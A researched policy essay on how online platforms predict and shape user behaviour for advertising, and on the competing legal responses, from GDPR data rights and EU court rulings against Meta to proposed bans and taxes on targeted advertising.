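# Rules to limit how online platforms predict and change behaviour

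## How platforms predict behaviour and how they can change it

Online platforms such as Google, Facebook and TikTok record what people do on their services and use the records to predict what each person will do next. The predictions earn money, mostly through advertising, because a business will pay more to reach someone who is likely to buy. The platforms also choose which posts and advertisements each person sees, and in what order, so they can change the behaviour they predict. Legislators and regulators have argued for about a decade over whether the law should limit this, and how. The European Union already regulates parts of it through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a consumer protection law, the Digital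 Fairness Act, which is not yet in force.

*Behavioural data* are records of what people do on or around a service, such as clicks, viewing time, purchases, location and messages to a chatbot. A *prediction product* is a forecast of people's behaviour that a platform sells, or uses to sell something else. *Behaviour modification* is any intervention by a platform that changes what a user does, whether or not the user notices. It includes harmless interventions, such as a phone alert that gets someone to answer the door for a parcel. Platforms serve two groups that often want different things. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) distinguishes a platform's *users*, whose behaviour it predicts, from its *business customers*, such as the advertisers and insurers who pay for the predictions.

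### One shopper's data

Google Analytics is software that website and app owners use to measure their visitors. When Google added predictions to it, Google used the example of a home improvement store that wanted more online sales. Suppose a woman visits that store's website three times in a fortnight, looks at cordless drills and leaves without buying.

The store's site logs what she does as a series of events. Google trains a model on such events from the store's own visitors. According to Google's *[GA4] Predictive metrics*, the model requires at least 1,000 returning users who bought something and at least 1,000 who did not, over a seven-day period within the last 28 days. Once the store meets this requirement, Analytics scores every active user once a day. *Purchase probability* is the chance that someone active in the last 28 days will buy within the next seven days. *Churn probability*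 is the chance that someone active in the last seven days will not return within the next seven.

The store can use the woman's score without looking at it. Analytics offers a ready-made audience called "Likely 7-day purchasers", which, according to Google's *About predictive audiences*, contains the users whose purchase probability is above the 90th percentile. For a store with 1,000 users, that is the top 100. "Likely" therefore means more likely than the store's other users, even at a shop where hardly anyone buys. Analytics automatically passes the audience to any advertising account the store has linked.

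Later the woman opens a page with space for an advertisement, and an auction decides who fills it. A second prediction comes in here. Where advertisers pay per click, the platform earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks, so it ranks the bids roughly by price multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. If a drill manufacturer bids $2 and the model gives its ad a 1 per cent chance, showing that ad is worth 2 cents on average. If the store bids $1 and its ad has a 3 per cent chance, that is worth 3 cents, and the lower bid wins. (Real auctions add other terms, such as a rating of the ad's quality.)

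She sees the store's ad, and whatever she does next is new data. If she buys, her record becomes another positive example for the model. If she scrolls past, that changes the system's later predictions about her.

Google tells store owners that people close to buying "are more easily convinced", and that a well-made follow-up can supply "that last nudge". That may be true, but the people with the highest predicted probability of buying are also the most likely to buy without an ad, so a high score cannot show whether an ad persuaded them. Businesses can also use churn probability to try to prevent the departures it predicts. In Google's example, an online publisher finds the readers least likely to return and advertises a popular article to them.

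### From predicting to changing

Platforms can also change behaviour by means other than advertising. Shmueli and Tafti describe three techniques that platforms have taken from behavioural psychology. A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or altering the incentives much. *Herding* means controlling key elements of someone's surroundings so that one course of action becomes the easy one. *Operant conditioning*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's term, uses rewards and penalties to strengthen some habits and weaken others.

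Software can now find out by itself which nudges work. An ordinary predictive model uses past records to estimate what a user will do, whereas a *reinforcement learning* system learns by acting. It uses the platform's data about a user to choose an action, such as showing a video or sending a notification at a certain hour, then records whether the action earned a reward, usually a click. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. Shmueli and Tafti cite Facebook's use of the method to make users more likely to tap notifications, and LinkedIn's use of a simpler, related method to place ads. The engineers specify the reward and the system finds which of its actions produce the behaviour, without anyone at the company having to decide to persuade users.

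The distinction between systems that predict behaviour and systems that change it is less clear in practice than in theory. A recommender system, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees, may only rank videos by predicted viewing time. But the ranking also affects what people watch, because they tend to watch the videos it makes most prominent.

### Zuboff's account

The best-known theory of this business model comes from Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, who named it "surveillance capitalism". In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) starts with Google before 2001, when it logged what people searched for and used all of this data to improve the search engine for them. She calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle". After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began using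 the logs to match advertisements to the people most likely to click them. Zuboff calls the data beyond what the service itself needed *behavioural surplus*. Google and its imitators process this surplus into prediction products and sell them in *behavioural futures markets* to businesses that profit from knowing what people will do. In her scheme, users are the source of the raw material rather than buyers, sellers or the product.

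She also argues that competition to make better predictions pushes firms to collect more data, and then more varied data, from the street and the living room as well as the browser. Eventually, she says, firms learn that they can forecast behaviour most reliably by shaping it themselves. She calls the methods they use to do this "economies of action". In *High tech is watching you*, a 2019 interview with the Harvard Gazette, she described a change from monitoring people to "actuating" them, a word she attributes to data scientists.

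Much of this is documented. Google used its search logs for advertising, and its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Its help pages now explain to shopkeepers how to target ads at people based on their predicted behaviour. Facebook has experimented on its users' emotions by altering their feeds. Zuboff says that many of her facts are well known and that her contribution is to develop a theory of them.

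Readers can reasonably disagree with her theory. The term "surplus" implies a boundary between the data a service needs and the data left over, but the same log of clicks can both improve search results and help price an ad. "Futures market" is a loose metaphor. Traders in wheat futures exchange contracts tied to a later delivery or price, whereas an advertiser in Google's auction buys space on a screen, and Google keeps the forecast that helped set the price. An insurer that buys risk scores on drivers would come closer to what she describes.

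Zuboff's weakest claim is that competition forces platforms to modify behaviour and that they can do it reliably. As part of her support, she cites a research director at the advisory firm Gartner, who said that connected devices will let businesses sell "guaranteed outcomes", and reasons that nobody could guarantee an outcome without the power to bring it about. But a sales promise is poor evidence that a business has that power. She also quotes a drugstore chain's chief data scientist, whom she does not name, on getting people to do things they otherwise would not have done, "even if it's just five percent of people". That is more concrete, but much more modest than the automation of human beings that she warns of. Her examples are also mixed, ranging from a phrase slipped into a news feed to a lender or insurer shutting down a car when a payment is late, which is coercion and needs no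 prediction. She grants that advertisers have always tried to shape customers, but argues that it is new for the shaping to be automatic, continuous and concealed from the people it acts on.

### Facebook's loyalty prediction

One product seems to fit her description closely. The Intercept's *Facebook Uses Artificial Intelligence to Predict Your Future Actions for Advertisers* (2018) reported on a confidential Facebook document about a service called "loyalty prediction". Facebook offered to search its more than 2 billion users for the millions "at risk" of leaving one brand for a competitor, so that an advertiser could reach them before they switched. The data it mentioned included location, device and Wi-Fi details, video viewing, friendships, and how closely a user resembled their friends. Facebook described the data as aggregated and anonymised, and advertisers would reach these users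 without receiving a list of them.

Facebook disputed part of the story, calling it a "mischaracterization" to say that its in-house machine-learning system, FBLearner Flow, served marketing purposes. It also pointed out that it had already said publicly that it used machine learning for ads. A spokesperson quoted by MIT Technology Review said Facebook "uses machine learning to show the right ad to the right person". The company did not tell The Intercept exactly which data fed the predictions, or whether political campaigns or health companies could use them. The Intercept's report is good evidence of what Facebook was offering to sell, but it doesn't show how well the product worked, because it gives no figure for how accurate the predictions were or how many wavering customers stayed.

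The law professor Frank Pasquale told The Intercept that such forecasts could become "self-fulfilling prophecies", because a company that has made a prediction has "a financial interest in making it true". This is a serious worry, but it fits loyalty prediction poorly, because a car maker that pays to learn which customers are about to leave wants to keep them, which would make the forecast wrong. The incentive Pasquale describes is stronger where a buyer judges the platform on accuracy alone, as an insurer might when it tests risk scores before paying for them. Shmueli and Tafti call acting on that incentive "predict-then-modify". Pasquale's other comparison, to a protection racket, fits loyalty prediction better. Facebook could watch for rivals winning over a brand's customers and charge the brand for keeping them, and it could use the same service to sell rivals the chance to win them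 over.

### Prediction, open influence and manipulation

Platforms can predict what people will do without trying to influence them, and can influence them without manipulating them, but arguments about platforms often skip these distinctions. In the publisher example, when the software estimates that a reader is unlikely to return next week, the publisher has only made a prediction. If it then emails her a discount under its own name, it is trying to influence her openly, because she can see who sent the email and what they want, and she can delete it. The publisher is manipulating her if the email falsely says that the offer ends at midnight, or if it holds the email back until the hour when her records show that she buys on impulse.

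A working definition of manipulation that fits these cases is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness in how they decide, and that would lose much of its force if they saw how it worked. Unlike the discount, the false deadline loses its force once people understand it.

Nearly every part of that definition is open to dispute. Zuboff treats concealment as central, but an endless feed can keep people scrolling even when they fully understand why it has no end. Counting that as manipulation means dropping the definition's final clause. A hidden intervention is also not necessarily manipulative. Shmueli and Tafti include comment moderation among the interventions that users see less clearly, and few people feel manipulated when a platform removes spam they never saw.

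The word "weakness" is also a problem, because it presupposes a standard of good decision-making. Enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out exploits inertia, yet many people consider it a kindness. Adding a requirement of harm to the definition would exclude the pension, but people would then have to argue about what is good for whom. Intent is another difficulty. A reinforcement learning system may learn that a certain user clicks more when tired and angry, and exploit this without any employee knowing. People who think manipulation requires intent would say that this is not manipulation. Statisticians also use "manipulate" for any deliberate change to a variable, without implying blame, and Shmueli and Tafti use the word in both senses.

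Google's "last nudge" falls somewhere in the middle. The woman can see that the store is advertising drills to her, but not that a model placed her in the top tenth that morning. It is unclear whether she would care.

### Assistants and agents

AI assistants widen the cycle by giving platforms more data about people and another way to influence them. A search query is a few words long, while someone talking to a chatbot will often explain the circumstances behind a question, such as a budget, a deadline or a dispute with a landlord. In 2019 Zuboff already treated the voice assistants Alexa and Google Home as channels for gathering behavioural data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, dated 21 October 2026, reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and carries advertising in 89 countries, with more than 100,000 advertisers since ads launched about eight months earlier.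 Advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

ChatGPT's ad system follows much the same steps as in the shopper's case, but uses a conversation instead of page views. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system turns the context of the chat into search queries and numerical representations, and retrieves possible ads. A language model interprets the chat and selects candidates, separate checks assess their relevance and likely engagement, and an auction sets the placement and price. The ad appears below the reply, and measurement tools then report what the user did. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also use the user's wider history with ChatGPT. OpenAI says that ads do not influence the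 answers and that advertisers do not see private conversations. Like Facebook's assurance in 2018, the second assurance limits what advertisers learn, but not what the platform itself may infer and charge for.

Conversation is the new channel of influence. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start talking to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. Unlike a banner, an agent can answer objections as they come up. Personal agents, which read email, book and buy on a user's behalf, could have even more influence. Such an agent has access to bills and appointments that no website would, and if it chooses a plumber instead of only suggesting one, the user may never get the chance to look at an advertisement and decide against it.

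### Where the views part

There are five competing views on what the law should do. The first is that it should give people control over the data about them. The second is that it should ban or restrict the trade in behavioural predictions. The third is that it should allow that trade but forbid manipulative and addictive design. The fourth is that it should hold platforms responsible for the effects of their systems, whatever the design. The fifth is that new limits would do more harm than good. Supporters of these views disagree about how much platforms change what people do, whether an auditor can tell if a platform predicted a user's behaviour or changed it, and what consent rules and advertising limits achieved in the places that tried them.

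## The view that people should control their own data

People who want stronger data rights accept influence that a person has chosen. A running coach who nags a client to get up at six doesn't violate her autonomy, because she asked for it and can cancel. Supporters of this view want platforms to offer similar terms. They think that if a user knows a platform records and predicts what she does, can refuse without losing much, and can change her mind later, she has accepted whatever influence follows.

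This position appeals mainly because nobody has to decide which influences are good for people. One person likes seeing ads for cordless drills, while another is trying to stop gambling and doesn't want any casino to know. A right to refuse targeting suits both, but a ban would override the first person's preference and having no rule would leave the second exposed. Lawmakers also don't have to define manipulation, which is hard to do.

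The idea is older than online platforms. Alan Westin, an American legal scholar, defined privacy in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination" in a 1983 ruling on a census. It reasoned in part that people who can't tell what others have recorded about them may avoid doing anything that stands out, such as going to a political meeting. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is the fullest attempt to put this view into law.

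### How the GDPR applies to one advertisement

Suppose the woman who looked at drills lives in Ireland. The first law that applies is the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law older than the GDPR. It requires the store to get her consent before it places a tracking cookie on her device, which is why websites have cookie banners. Cookies that are strictly necessary for a service she asked for are exempt.

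The store and the advertising platform then each need a *legal basis*, meaning a ground that the GDPR accepts for using her data. Three of the six matter for advertising. *Contract* covers data that a firm needs to deliver what she signed up for. *Legitimate interest* covers uses that serve the firm's own purposes, provided her interests don't outweigh them. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), from BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, explains that *consent* must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. Platforms care a great deal about which basis applies because it determines how she can refuse. Under contract, she can refuse only by leaving the service. A platform relying on legitimate interest can use her data until she objects, while one relying on consent has to wait until she agrees.

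*Purpose limitation* means that a firm must state why it is collecting data and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose. If the store took her address to deliver a drill, it can't simply pass the address to an insurer that wants to price her home cover. *Data minimisation* limits the data to what is necessary for the stated purpose. This limit is harder to apply to predictions, because almost any extra fact about someone might improve a forecast slightly. A platform whose stated purpose is "showing relevant ads" can therefore argue that it needs all the data it can collect.

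She also has a right to object under Article 21. A firm that relies on legitimate interest can sometimes override her objection by showing compelling reasons. But if she objects to direct marketing, which she can do at any time without giving a reason, the firm must stop using her data for it, including for any related profiling.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or "similarly significant" effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The drill ad's effects almost certainly aren't significant enough to qualify. In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, the data protection authorities accept that this is true of most targeted ads, but give the contrary example of someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans and falls further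 into debt. Article 22 is more useful against prediction products that companies sell. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover an insurer's risk score, but probably not a click probability used in only one auction.

### The two Court of Justice rulings

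Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has relied on all three legal bases. It first treated personalised advertising as part of its contract with users. Ireland's data protection authority rejected this and gave Meta three months to comply. According to the law firm William Fry, the company switched to legitimate interest in April 2023, and then to consent after the Court of Justice ruled against it.

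In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Meta to stop combining users' data from different sources without their consent. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, decided on 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a competition authority investigating an abuse of market power may consider whether a firm has broken the GDPR, provided the authority cooperates with the data protection authorities.

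The Court then narrowed the legal bases for processing personal data. A firm can rely on contract only where the processing is objectively indispensable to the service, and the Court doubted that personalisation is indispensable to a social network. IAPP's *CJEU rules competition authorities can determine GDPR infringements* quotes the Court's finding that Meta "cannot justify, as a legitimate interest," using data for personalised advertising without consent. This applies even though Facebook is free, because users still wouldn't reasonably expect their data to be used this way without their consent.

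That left consent, which the Court held people can validly give to a dominant firm. But the firm's dominance counts against the consent being valid, because users with no other service to turn to are less free to refuse. Users must be able to refuse the advertising and keep the service, and the firm must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". On the day of the ruling, the campaign group noyb, founded by the Austrian privacy lawyer Max Schrems, wrote that the Court had "largely closed the doors" to using personal data beyond what Meta's core services needed, unless users freely consented. Four months later Meta launched a paid subscription, which it has defended by citing the ruling.

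Schrems v Meta, decided on 4 October 2024, was about how much data a platform may use. SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024) describes how Schrems had received ads aimed at gay men. He had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion, but said he had not put it on his Facebook profile. The Court held that data minimisation forbids a social network from using all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. It also held that Schrems's public remark did not entitle Meta to personalise his ads using other data about his orientation gathered from outside websites and apps. noyb's *CJEU* (2024) claimed that Meta had until then used all the personal data it had ever collected for advertising.

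The Court gave no figure for how long a platform may keep a record of a click, so regulators and national courts will have to work out the limits. Data minimisation also fits a little awkwardly with the idea that each person should decide, because it applies even to people who have consented. Someone who would gladly let Meta use ten years of her history can't waive it. Supporters can reply that nobody can give informed consent to unlimited collection. That seems right to me as a description of the law's reasoning, but it means the GDPR is partly a cap on data use and partly a system of personal control.

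### Consent or pay

In November 2023 Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting personalised ads and paying for a version without ads, at first €9.99 a month on the web. Three data protection authorities asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, whether people who face such a choice consent freely. In its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), the EDPB answered that on large platforms they mostly don't, and urged platforms to consider also offering a free version without behavioural advertising. The law firm Hunton points out that the opinion is non-binding and leaves room for case-by-case assessment.

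The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", gave the European Commission a stronger tool. Gatekeepers must get consent to use personal data from third parties for advertising, and must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service. In mid-2024 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's two options did not meet these requirements.

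That November, Meta cut the subscription price and let users who chose ads go on to a second screen, where they could pick "less personalised" ones based mainly on what they were looking at during that session. Many may never have reached that screen. BEUC reproduces an intermediate screen that told people they were "all set" after the first choice. This was plainly misleading, but BEUC has no usage figures to support its inference that the vast majority stopped there.

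On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because the original model gave users no genuine choice over how Meta used their data (Euronews, 2026). The decision did not cover the November 2024 version. Belga News Agency's *Meta appeals €200 million EU fine over data practices* reports that Meta appealed and called the decision "both incorrect and unlawful", and that Tim Lamb, a Meta vice president, argued that the 2023 ruling had allowed subscriptions. MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025) summarises Meta's court pleadings, which also complain that the Commission ignored the views of data protection authorities and refused Meta access to information.

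Meta is right that the ruling mentions a fee, but the Court allowed one only "if necessary", and it was interpreting the GDPR. The DMA separately requires an equivalent service, and the General Court will have to decide whether a paid version can satisfy that requirement.

In December 2025 Meta agreed to offer EU users a choice between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less data for less personalised ads. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described this as the first such choice on Meta's networks. According to LexisNexis, a spokesman called it a "very good step forward" but said that it did not automatically close the case.

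The new screens appeared in January 2026, and BEUC still objects to them. Users must choose between paying and seeing ads before they can make a choice about personalisation, and BEUC thinks the personalised option is probably preselected. Meta warns those who choose less personalisation that ad breaks may interrupt their browsing. BEUC argues that having less data doesn't force Meta to add interruptions. The DMA requires that these users get an equivalent service, and ad breaks make the service worse, even if Meta needs them to make up for the lower revenue from less targeted ads.

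This dispute shows a difficulty with the control view, because the platform designs the screen on which people decide whether to let it influence them. It can use the same techniques there as elsewhere, such as preselecting one option or describing another in a discouraging way. BEUC asked the Commission in March 2026 to consider daily penalties. Neither the Commission's case nor Meta's appeal seems to have been settled by late 2026, more than eight years after the GDPR took effect.

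### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify several EU digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that a record could count as personal for a company able to identify someone from it but not for a company that couldn't. Another would have made it easier to justify automated decisions under Article 22 as necessary for a contract. A third would have let people set their tracking preferences once, for instance in their browser, and required websites to respect them.

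The EU's member states have dropped much of this in the Council. Their negotiating position of 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An early Council draft, which the digital rights network EDRi analysed in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), had already left out the Article 22 amendment.

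The member states also rejected the browser setting, the only part of the package that civil society groups had welcomed. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) explains that Germany and France opposed it because they feared for European businesses. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that industry lobbied intensely, with Google playing a central role. The Council would instead exempt more cookies from the consent requirement, including those used to measure audiences, and bar websites from asking again for four months after someone has answered. It would also let companies rely on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data, though people would have a right to object.

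For supporters of control, losing the browser setting is a setback because it would have moved the choice away from screens that websites design. The loss isn't final, since the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and the two institutions must then negotiate. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counted more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy rules in Parliament.

### Off switches

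A right to object in effect lets people turn off targeted advertising. Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner in Britain, which kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, managed to use it against Meta. She said that Facebook had begun showing her ads about babies before she had told people she was pregnant. She sued in 2022, relying on the right to object to direct marketing. Meta argued that its ads were not direct marketing, because it aimed them at groups of at least 100 people and not at individuals. The UK's data protection regulator intervened on her side.

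In March 2025, shortly before the trial, Meta settled with O'Carroll and agreed to stop using her data to target ads at her. A settlement sets no precedent, so other British users can't rely on it in court. That autumn Meta announced a subscription without ads for the UK, from £2.99 a month. Most people there would therefore have to pay for something close to what O'Carroll got by suing.

The DSA extends the idea to feeds. Under Article 38, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. A video app might rank clips by date or by popularity in the user's country. Companies can still make profiling the default, and an off switch does nothing for someone who never finds it. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court, ruling at first instance in a case that the Dutch group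 Bits of Freedom had brought, ordered Meta to make the alternative feed easy to reach and to stop its apps from reverting to the profiled one. (For minors the DSA goes further and bans advertising based on profiling.)

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, go further in some respects. Article 17 requires providers of any size to let users switch off personalised recommendations, whereas the DSA has a size threshold. Users must also be able to select or delete the tags the algorithm uses to describe them. Someone who no longer wants to see diet videos could remove that tag and keep the rest of her recommendations, which is closer to how people want to use a feed than turning off all personalisation. But the rules also require providers to register influential algorithms with the authorities and to promote "mainstream values", and they give users no control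 over what the state wants them to see.

### Does controlling data control the effects?

Critics object that data law regulates a system's inputs, while any harm comes from its outputs. An endless feed can keep someone up late using only a list of popular videos. A shop can show every visitor a false countdown without knowing anything about them. Someone who has used every right in the GDPR is still exposed to both. The law also imposes much the same duties on a platform that profiles people to help them find a dentist as on one that profiles them to find when they spend most recklessly.

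Supporters can reply with good reason that control over data limits personalised influence. To exploit a particular woman's habit of buying on impulse late at night, a platform needs her purchase times. If she can withhold them, it has to use tricks that work on people in general. Supporters can also point out that Article 22 does address effects, and that consumer law already deals with false countdowns. Regulating effects more broadly would also require officials to decide which changes in behaviour are bad, which supporters want to avoid. But in making this reply, they accept that data rights need other laws beside them. How much this weakens their view depends on how much of a platform's influence comes from knowing the individual and how much from its general design.

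### Other people's data

Salomé Viljoen, an American legal scholar, makes a more fundamental objection in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that data law concentrates on the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data. Companies mostly value data for what they reveal about groups of people with something in common. This creates "horizontal" relations between people who may never meet, in which one person's choices affect the others. In one of her examples, a person shares photographs of tattoos, and the police later use a system built on such pictures to treat someone else's tattoo as a sign of gang membership. Getting better consent from the first person would not have helped the second, who never had a say.

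One person's refusal changes little, as the drill shopper's case shows. Google trains its model on at least 2,000 of the store's returning users, so withdrawing her record barely affects it. The model will still have learned from the others that people who look at drills three times in a fortnight often buy one. If she refuses tracking and then opens a page of drill reviews, an advertiser can still infer a good deal about her from the page alone. Facebook's loyalty prediction even used data about people's friends.

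Supporters can answer that a model trained on other people's data doesn't affect a person until someone applies it to her, which usually requires data about her. The GDPR covers that data, so she can object to the profiling even though she can't undo the model's training on other people's data. This answer works fairly well for targeted ads, but less well where the system needs only a fact she can't withhold, such as her postcode on an insurance form, or where a company changes its prices or default feed for everyone because of what it learned from people who agreed to share their data.

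Supporters of individual control can also point to collective forms of control. The GDPR lets organisations such as noyb bring complaints on people's behalf, and its data minimisation rule protects everyone, including people who click "accept". Viljoen goes further and proposes that public institutions decide democratically which uses of data serve the people they affect. These institutions could forbid some uses that most individuals would accept and permit others, such as medical research, that a few would refuse. Supporters of individual control can accept a few such limits. But if predictions about each person depend mainly on what everyone else discloses, no individual acting alone can make the most important decisions about data.

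## The view that the trade in behavioural predictions should be banned or cut back

People who want to ban or shrink the trade in behavioural predictions accept that better consent screens won't achieve much if one person's refusal barely affects what a platform can predict about her. They add that as long as a platform earns more from predictable users, it has a reason to collect more data and make people more predictable. Rules on consent and design leave that reason in place and rely on firms to act against their own financial interests, so supporters of a ban or cutback would rather remove the revenue from predictions.

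A simplified case shows where the incentive comes from. Suppose a page has room for one ad, for drills or for garden furniture, and either advertiser pays $1 per click. A visitor with no settled taste has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on whichever ad she sees, so the platform earns 50 cents on average. (Real click rates are far lower.) If her taste hardens so that she would click on drills 90 per cent of the time and on furniture 10 per cent, a platform that knows this shows her drills and earns an average of 90 cents. It earns the same from another visitor whose taste has hardened equally towards furniture. A platform that can't tell the two visitors apart has to show both the same ad, and still averages 50 cents per visitor. So only the platform with profiles gains when people settle into separate, predictable habits.

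Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that software trained to maximise clicks can learn this strategy without anyone intending it. Zuboff thinks firms have adopted it knowingly. The arithmetic doesn't prove either claim, because a platform may have an incentive to change people without being able to. Supporters think the incentive is reason enough for a rule, just as judges have to withdraw from cases about companies whose shares they own, even if nobody has proved that the shares would sway them.

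Campaigners also object to the trade's side effects. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, said in *Bill to Ban Surveillance Advertising Introduced* (2022) that advertisers can use targeting to aim scams at marginalised communities, or to keep housing and job ads from them. In Germany, Dachwitz's *Eine verpasste Chance* (2026) describes how location data that companies had supposedly collected only for advertising reached data brokers, and how reporters found the movements of senior EU officials in the data.

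A 570-page study that the consultancy AWO wrote for the European Commission gives campaigners some support. According to Dachwitz (2026), in *Bei Online-Werbung versagt die europäische Tech-Regulierung*, the study traces most of the harms of online advertising to the market's dependence on personal data. It also cites an estimate that fraud, such as fake clicks by bots, may have taken a quarter of EU advertising spending in 2025. However, the abstract of the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) recommends filling gaps in the law to improve transparency and user control, a much milder measure than a ban.

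### A ban on selling predictions

Zuboff wants democracies to outlaw behavioural futures markets, as they have outlawed markets in human organs and human beings. The comparison is meant to show why consent isn't enough. In most countries, people can't legally sell a kidney even if they freely agree to, because legislators object to the market itself and not only to how it treats particular sellers.

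The simplest version of her ban would stop companies from selling forecasts of an identifiable person's behaviour. Insurers could no longer buy risk scores on drivers, but Google's ad auction would remain legal because Google doesn't sell its click predictions. To cover the auction, the law would have to ban platforms from using such forecasts to price or place anything they sell to third parties. That wording would also cover the fraud checks that banks buy and the credit scores that lenders use, so legislators would need a list of exceptions. Legislators have made such exceptions for the human body (Americans can sell blood plasma but not kidneys), though predictions have many more uses. No legislature seems to have adopted a ban this wide.

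### The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act

A ban on targeted advertising is narrower and easier to draft. Representatives Anna Eshoo and Jan Schakowsky and Senator Cory Booker, all Democrats, proposed one for the United States in January 2022. The bill would stop advertising networks and "facilitators" from using personal data to target ads, except for a broad location such as a municipality, according to the Office of Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Eshoo, Booker Introduce Bill to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2022). A facilitator is a business that is paid to disseminate ads and processes personal information to do so, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' briefings. This definition would cover both Facebook and Google.

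The bill has a separate, looser rule for advertisers. Advertisers could not target people using data from third parties, or data that identify someone as belonging to a protected class, such as a race or religion. The store the drill shopper visited could apparently still email her about drills if she had given it her address. It could not ask Google to find her on other websites on the grounds that its software had put her in the top tenth of likely buyers. It could still advertise beside a review of cordless drills, because the bill expressly allows *contextual advertising*, which depends on what someone is looking at or searching for rather than on who they are.

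The lawyers Hutnik and Schneider (2022) note that private parties could sue under the bill, as could the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. A platform therefore could not avoid the law by outlasting one underfunded regulator.

Senator Ron Wyden, a co-sponsor, said that the bill would "take a sledgehammer to the incentive to design platforms" in harmful ways, according to Next TV's *New Bill 'Attacks' Big Tech Over Targeted Advertising*. Eshoo and Schakowsky reintroduced the bill in September 2023. LegiScan's *Banning Surveillance Advertising Act of 2023* (2023) lists its referral to a House subcommittee four days later as the last action. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, so Wyden's claim was never tested.

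### Maryland's limit on collection

Legislators can also restrict the data used for advertising rather than the advertising itself. Most American state privacy laws limit collection to what suits the purposes a company has disclosed, which leaves much the same loophole as the GDPR's data minimisation rule. The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, instead lets a company collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the consumer asked for.

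Under this test, a shop that delivers a drill may collect the buyer's address but not a record of what the buyer read that week, even if its privacy policy mentions "advertising". The standard rises to "strictly necessary" for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, which companies may not sell even if the person consents. They also may not sell the data of someone they knew or should have known was under 18, or use it for targeted advertising.

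The law's effect on ordinary targeted ads for adults is less clear. People don't visit a shop to be profiled, which suggests that collecting data for that purpose is unlawful. Yet the law also gives adults a right to opt out of targeted advertising, which would be pointless if the advertising were already illegal. That right covers only ads based on people's activity across unaffiliated websites. It doesn't cover ads that a platform bases on what people do within its own service, where the largest platforms can learn a great deal. How much the law restricts therefore depends on how the courts and Maryland's attorney general, who enforces it, interpret the word "necessary".

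Republicans in Congress had planned to override state privacy laws with a federal one. Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026) reports that Democratic gains in the November 2026 elections upended that plan. Maryland's stricter law will therefore probably be tested for longer. Other states still prefer the control approach. MediaPost's *Vermont Passes Opt-Out Privacy Bill* (2026) reports that Vermont lawmakers passed a bill letting residents opt out of a common form of ad targeting, which otherwise stays legal.

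### Taxing the revenue

In a 2019 *New York Times* article, Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital ads instead of a ban. The rate would rise with company size. Romer hoped that companies would avoid the tax, which they could do by selling ad-free subscriptions. The rising rate would also give the largest companies a reason to split up. With a tax, officials also don't have to judge which ads or algorithms are harmful.

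A tax on targeted ads changes a platform's behaviour only if the rate is high enough. Suppose a targeted ad earns $3 and a contextual one in the same space earns $2. A 10 per cent tax on targeted ads leaves the platform with $2.70, so it keeps targeting. It would switch only if the rate exceeded a third, the share of the $3 that targeting adds. The tax would also have to exempt contextual ads, because if both were taxed at the same percentage, targeted ads would still earn more at any rate below 100 per cent.

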